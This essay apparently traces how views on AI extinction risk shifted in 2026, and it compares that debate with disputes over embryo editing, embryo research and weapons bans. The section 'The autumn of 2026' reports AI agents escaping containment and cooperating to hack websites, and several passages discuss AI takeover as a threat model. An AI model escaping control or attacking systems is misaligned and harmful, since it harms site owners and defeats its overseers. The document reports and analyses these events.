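Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. On the olympiad question, the experts gave the right answer 3.7 times the probability the superforecasters did. The ratios for the four tests are each between 2 and 4 in the experts' favor. Multiplying them gives about 65 to 1, but this overstates the evidence, because all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models and are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

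The experts' advantage also disappeared on other subjects. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were also further off on how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. They seem to have expected faster progress than the superforecasters on every subject, which was right for AI and wrong for climate technology. The two groups were therefore about equally accurate overall, and individual forecasters in both did no better than a rule that assumes no change or one that continues the current trend.

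The most important result for the AI debate is that accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-range risk, perhaps because skill at predicting next year's test scores does not help much in predicting extinction.

The olympiad result should still have affected the skeptics' views. Many of them thought the danger was small partly because they expected AI to develop slowly. The median skeptic in the 2023 project expected AI to replace humans as the main force in the world around 2450. Someone who gave a 2.3% chance to a result that happened by the forecast date has a reason to revise that timetable. The scoring compares old forecasts with outcomes, so it can't show whether any skeptics did.

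### The autumn of 2026

Larger surprises followed during the summer, when AI agents broke out of containment and cooperated to hack websites. One incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, says that people he met while away from work had heard of it but did not know what to make of it.

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 9. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, at OpenAI and Anthropic, and he accused both of racing toward AI that improves itself. Hours earlier, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, had written that he was asking himself "for the first time" whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Other researchers had resigned with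 similar warnings before, but this time, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, important staff who remained at Anthropic publicly endorsed the warning. Within days, the heads of several leading companies called for a slowdown, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe in *AISN #81*. Under the money explanation, we would expect people who keep their jobs to keep quiet, so the staff's public support counts somewhat against it, though dissent is less risky once the boss agrees.

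The mathematical results came in the same months. In September OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, for the case where an outside force acts on the fluid. The solution built on an approach developed by human mathematicians. On October 6, according to Häggström's *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (2026), the company announced 722 manuscripts, each solving a well-known open problem. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed on November 20.

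The Riemann proof is an especially useful test because people had named it beforehand. Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), says that for three decades it was the obvious mathematical warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and that a week before the announcement forecasters still expected it in 2035. He argues that the methods should work for anything people can test, including building better AI. That last step is an inference that people can reasonably dispute. A proof is strong evidence that AI can do very hard intellectual work, but much weaker evidence about whether an AI will pursue goals nobody intended, which is the other half of the argument for catastrophe.

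### People who changed their position

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made the clearest public reversal. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) writes that twenty years ago he and his most skeptical colleagues would have called an AI takeover implausible because there would be many warning signs first, such as agents escaping from containment and AI solving the great mathematical problems. He thinks both have now happened, and he says that Yudkowsky was right about the greatest challenge of our lifetimes and that he himself was wrong. Aaronson was not a typical skeptic, since he had spent two years working on safety at OpenAI, but he stuck to the test he remembered setting, as someone who disagrees reasonably should.

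The British mathematician Timothy Gowers moved less far. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. He mainly argued then that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now calls his old objections "layer-1 arguments", the kind that come to mind first and that the other side answered long ago. He takes the danger seriously but remains too uncertain to recommend any particular view.

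Gowers's account supports the reused-arguments explanation and Field's suggestion that some skeptics don't know the research. It also adds an obstacle that none of the five explanations fully covers. Gowers had avoided the subject, though no group was pressuring him, because he feared he would end up with a moral duty to do something about it. He had once avoided Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* for the same reason, and went on eating meat.

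He started reading because a fellow mathematician, Jacob Tsimerman, asked him to join the advisory panel of a new institute. Tsimerman had won a Fields Medal in the summer of 2026 and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research for AI safety. According to Kahan's account, a messenger like this should work best. Another possibility is that mathematicians were the first academics to see AI do their own jobs and had better evidence than most.

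On September 16, 42 mathematicians sent a letter about AI existential risk to the president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, says that mathematicians can see for themselves how fast AI is improving, without relying on companies that might be exaggerating. The organizers turned away potential signatories with industry ties, which was a sensible answer to the accusation that the alarm is marketing. Terence Tao supported the letter and published Green's post on his blog, but could not sign because he had collaborated with AI companies.

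Forecasters who already worked on AI also moved closer together. In November the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and Ege Erdil, who has long expected slower progress. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that they agreed on far more than he had expected. Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to AI improving so fast before 2029 that it surpasses every human expert. They agreed that this difference was not huge and that either figure called for serious planning. But Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, while Erdil's median date for the automation of all work is 2040, so they could disagree for the next decade about whether AI progress is behind schedule.

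### People who did not

Jerry Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI in 1979, calls the idea that machines will rise up and wipe out humanity "complete and absolute nonsense". In an interview with Lehmann (2026), *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*, he describes the public debate as a "clown show" of communities with different interests and says people should worry about nearer dangers such as cyberattacks, though he takes AI agents more seriously than chatbots.

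In late November a researcher told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI can't be truly creative because it has never thought of a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, calls this moving the goalposts. He may be right, depending on what the researcher said before the proof. Someone who always thought that asking good questions was the hard part hasn't changed their standard. This is why it helps to write the test down in advance, as the forecasters did.

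Arvind Narayanan is the most instructive case because he has restated his view several times. The starting point is *AI as Normal Technology*, his April 2025 essay with Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute. In a talk in Seoul on July 9, 2026, he said the framework was correct and useful "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI starts to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he adds that he takes self-improvement seriously but that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work.

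In the same month Narayanan made what sounds like a large concession. Kling (2026), in *AI Links, 7/18/2026*, quotes him as saying that AI will do any task that people can specify precisely enough. People would keep the work that nobody can specify, including deciding what to do next. On October 9, after the resignations and most of the mathematical results, he argued much as before on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) that AI is similar enough to earlier revolutionary technologies that we have a road map for it. In November he, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani founded a research organization on the same principles. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organizations can change will limit its effects.

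A mathematical proof is about the most precisely specified task there is, so Narayanan's July statement covers the autumn's results, and they give him little reason to change his mind. He made the statement before most of them, so it would be unfair to accuse him of changing his criteria to fit them. But the phrase "unless and until" means that almost no event except self-improvement could count against the framework. That condition is fair only if he says what would meet it.

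Kapoor and colleagues have begun to do this. They plan regular tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended research, and in the first one, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. But *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) cites some evidence on the other side. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping to build them. This speedup is a step toward a break with the past, though not a break in itself, and it came sooner than people who expect gradual change would have predicted.

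Williams, a philosopher who shares much of Narayanan's skepticism, thinks skeptics should now admit that their opponents were right about the direction of events. He says the best remaining arguments are about speed and scale.

### Forecasts moved more than values

Nearly all the people who changed their position in 2026 changed a forecast. In *The Education of a Doomer*, the programmer Fernando Borretti (2026) lists his old and new beliefs side by side. He used to think that automation would go on making people richer, that engineers would solve alignment (making AI do what people intend) by ordinary experiment, and that people would want to keep control. He now doubts all three, but he wants the same things from life. He would happily live on a state income and read books, but he no longer expects a state to go on paying people who have neither economic nor political power. Gowers similarly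 changed his forecast, not how much he cared about his grandson.

People whose objections rest on values had less reason to change their minds. A proof about prime numbers has no bearing on whether schools should use chatbots, or on whether reducing present injustice deserves more money than preventing future extinction. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk in a series on AI in education, Watters (2026) rejects even Narayanan's label for AI, "normal technology".

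This pattern fits the reasonable-disagreement explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. People who change their minds are more likely to write about it than people who don't, so a collection of essays makes change look more common than it is. Many of these writers also didn't belong to a skeptical camp, so they had no jobs or conferences there to lose. Sending Field's questionnaire to the same 111 experts again would give much better evidence than more blog posts.

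### Before and after the edited babies

In 2015, Chinese scientists surprised the field of heritable genome editing by editing human embryos that could not develop. David Baltimore, Jennifer Doudna and 16 colleagues then published an article that strongly discouraged anyone from using the technique to start a pregnancy for the time being, but supported continued discussion and research. Edward Lanphier's group wanted scientists to stop editing human embryos altogether.

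In November 2018, the public learned that He Jiankui had used edited human embryos to start pregnancies. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that most strains of HIV need to enter cells, in embryos from couples in which the father had HIV. Twin girls had already been born, and a third child was born in 2019. The medical case was very weak because doctors can already prevent infection from the father by washing the sperm. The edits also did not match the natural variant known to protect people from HIV, and they seemed to differ between some of the twins' cells.

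Almost everyone in both camps condemned He Jiankui's experiment, and each camp took it as support for its earlier position. Supporters of regulated use concluded that scientists needed standards clear enough that nobody could claim to be following them while doing such an experiment. Opponents concluded that scientists could not regulate themselves, and Baltimore agreed that self-regulation had failed. Jern and colleagues showed that drawing opposite conclusions from the same event need not be irrational if people already disagree about something relevant to it. Here, the camps already disagreed about whether He was a rogue or a product of his field.

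A few people did change their position. In 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists called for a worldwide moratorium lasting perhaps five years. One of them, the Nobel laureate Paul Berg, had signed the milder article of 2015. Once the moratorium expired, a country could allow a particular use if it announced the plan, justified it and had broad agreement in its own society. The call was stricter than the 2015 article about when editing could begin, but it did not advance the question of whether editing could ever be right. In 2020 the international commission that the academies had set up also said the technique was not ready, and described a narrow first use for couples with serious single-gene diseases and few or no other options.

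Governments did more than the scientists to restrict heritable genome editing. In 2021 a Chinese law made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited heritable editing and none expressly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has used the annual budget to stop the drug regulator from considering applications involving it.

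In May 2025 three organizations that represent developers of gene and cell therapies asked for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. That year a second American company, Manhattan Genomics, began trying to develop embryo editing, as Preventive was already doing. At the end of 2025 no government had licensed a trial.

He Jiankui's experiment was poor evidence on the question that divided the camps. It showed that somebody would break the rules, but it could not show whether careful editing would be safe, because he had not been careful, or whether parents ought to choose their children's genes. The reasonable-disagreement and group-identity explanations therefore both predicted the small effect. The venue explanation predicted more specifically that a scientific academy would respond to a moral shock by commissioning a technical report, as the academies did.

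### Drones over Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the closest thing to a field test of autonomous weapons. Jamming often cuts the radio link between a small drone and its pilot, so both armies have given drones software that can follow a target over the last stretch without a signal. In most cases a person still picks the target, so these drones fall just outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Letting the software pick the target would be a small further step, and in 2023 Ukraine's digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, called fully autonomous killer drones "a logical and inevitable next step".

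Campaigners took the same developments as proof that time was running out. At a conference in Vienna in 2024, Austria's foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called this the Oppenheimer moment of his generation. Few, if any, governments or campaign groups appear to have switched sides because of the war in Ukraine. More governments have come to support negotiations since 2024, and the war may have made the subject feel urgent to them, but most were already sympathetic. Armies with the technology grew more attached to it. The Geneva conference of November 2026 ended with a weaker mandate than the majority wanted.

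The war has also done little to settle the dispute between Arkin and Sparrow, since neither army publishes figures that would show whether machines harm fewer civilians than soldiers do. It has shown, as neither man had denied, that autonomy is useful when an enemy jams the radio.

### Fourteen days

In the following cases, people settled all or most of a dispute while many of them kept their principles. The oldest case is about research on human embryos. After the first test-tube baby was born in 1978, the British government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock what scientists should be allowed to do. In 1984 the committee proposed that a licensing body should permit research on embryos up to 14 days after fertilization, and that research on older embryos should be a crime. At about 14 days, a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, after which an embryo can no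 longer split into twins.

Warnock knew that development has no sharp moral boundary. The committee chose a limit in days because the public needed one that anyone could check. Three members dissented and wanted no embryo research. Parliament wrote the limit into law in 1990.

Persuasion played a larger part than the usual account suggests. In February 1985 British members of parliament voted 238 to 66 for a bill that would have banned embryo research, and it failed only because it ran out of time. In April 1990 they voted 364 to 193 to allow the research. Scientists had campaigned hard between the two votes, and days before the second, a London team reported the first pregnancies after testing embryos for inherited disease. Seeing a benefit seems to have moved many undecided members, but some of the change was due to turnout, since far more members voted in 1990.

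People who think an embryo has full moral status from conception lost outright under the 14-day limit on embryo research. Scientists gave up very little, because nobody could then keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for close to 14 days. In 2016 two teams grew embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule, and the dispute returned. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research dropped its absolute ban on growing embryos past 14 days, and in 2024 Britain's fertility regulator backed an extension to 28 days. Opponents had warned in the 1980s that the limit would be extended. The reasonable-disagreement explanation predicted both the compromise and its weakness, since neither side had ever believed that 14 days was the right limit.

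### Mitochondria and plants

Britain used a different method in 2015, when it became the first country to legalize mitochondrial donation. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, carry 37 genes, and faults in them can cause fatal disease. Doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or embryo with healthy mitochondria. Any daughter will pass on the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so the change is heritable.

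The fertility regulator commissioned several scientific reviews and a public consultation, and the House of Commons then approved the technique by 382 votes to 128. Approval was easier partly because the government defined genetic modification as changes to nuclear DNA only. Even Robert Winston, a fertility doctor who supported the technique, said that of course it was genetic modification. Doctors in Newcastle reported in July 2025 that seven women had given birth to eight children using the technique. All the children were healthy at birth, though some carried low levels of the faulty mitochondria.

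The British dispute has mostly stayed quiet, partly because very few families are involved and the disease is terrible. But people lost a simple rule against heritable changes. A supporter of embryo editing can now ask why replacing 37 genes is acceptable but correcting one is not. The venue explanation fits this case well, since the consultation and the reviews dealt mainly with safety and benefit, and the definition kept the larger question out of the vote.

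The European Union is trying something similar with plants. In 2018 its highest court ruled that the strict law on genetically modified organisms also covers plants made with newer techniques such as CRISPR. In 2023 the European Commission proposed exempting plants whose changes could also have come from ordinary breeding. Parliament backed an amended version in February 2024 by 307 votes to 263. In December 2025 negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal, which both institutions still had to adopt formally.

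Under the deal, plants with a limited number of edits would escape most of the old rules, unless they were edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides. Sellers would have to label the seeds but not the food, so shoppers who want to avoid edited crops would lose the label they rely on. Organic farming would still exclude the plants. Much of the late bargaining was about patents and whether a few seed companies would control the new varieties. *Scientific Controversies as Proxy Politics* argues that the old fight over GM crops was really about who runs farming. If so, one would expect it to resume over patents and control of the new varieties.

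### Stem cells without embryos

Sometimes a new technique removes the need to settle an ethical dispute. Scientists first grew human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any tissue, in 1998, and had to destroy embryos to get them. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding to research on existing cell lines, and he later vetoed two bills that would have lifted the restriction. The two sides disagreed about when life begins, and neither had new arguments.

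In 2006 the Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells by adding four genes. He and a team in Wisconsin each did the same with human cells in 2007. Yamanaka has said he looked for another way to make stem cells after seeing an embryo under a friend's microscope and thinking of his daughters. Ian Wilmut, who had cloned Dolly the sheep, announced he would give up cloning human embryos for stem cells and use the new approach.

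The dispute over embryonic stem cells faded without settling the disagreement about embryos. Opponents could support research on stem cells made without embryos, scientists could obtain those cells more easily, and fewer careers depended on the old method. But opponents lost the legal fight. President Obama lifted Bush's restriction on federal funding in 2009, a lawsuit against the new policy ended in 2013 without much public attention, and some laboratories and clinical trials still use embryonic cells.

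None of the five explanations predicted this, because they all describe why people keep arguing, and Yamanaka's technique changed what there was to argue about. It worked because destroying embryos was only a means to treatments that both sides wanted. When parents want to choose a child's traits, or a company aims to build superintelligence, the disputed thing is the goal itself. The technique has also raised new questions. Scientists can now use stem cells to build structures that resemble early embryos, and are trying to turn reprogrammed cells into eggs and sperm. If they succeed, couples could produce hundreds of embryos, which would make heritable editing much more practical.

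### Lasers, mines and cluster bombs

Weapons treaties are the best test of the venue explanation, because governments tried both kinds of venue. In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, under the same consensus rule that has held up the talks on autonomous weapons. The Red Cross had campaigned on the issue since the late 1980s. The United States had been developing such lasers, and the decisive change came when it gave them up as a matter of policy weeks before the conference.

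The power to veto a ban doesn't prevent one if no government wants to use its veto. No army relied on blinding lasers, and the treaty still allowed the lasers that armies did rely on to measure distance and guide bombs. Governments lost little, and the dispute has hardly returned. This counts against a strong version of the venue explanation and supports the skeptics who say that military interests decide. It also suggests that the best time to ban a weapon is before armies depend on it, and the use of drones in Ukraine means that this time is passing.

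Landmines were different because armies had millions of them. In May 1996 the same convention tightened its rules on mines but did not ban them. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in little more than a year to sign a ban. They negotiated the text in Oslo under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for an exception for Korea, among other changes, and left when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 countries signed. Norway followed the same route with cluster munitions after the consensus talks failed in November 2006, and governments adopted a treaty in Dublin in May 2008.

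The venue explanation predicted both results, including how quickly they came. The majority went ahead without the United States, Russia and China, major powers that have joined neither treaty. Even so, members of the landmine treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013.

Then Russia invaded Ukraine, and both armies used cluster munitions and mines. The United States, bound by neither treaty, sent Ukraine cluster shells in 2023 and landmines in 2024. Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025. That year Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland announced that they were leaving the landmine treaty, and Ukraine said it would stop applying it. These governments still described mines as terrible weapons, but they had decided they needed them because Russia was across the border.
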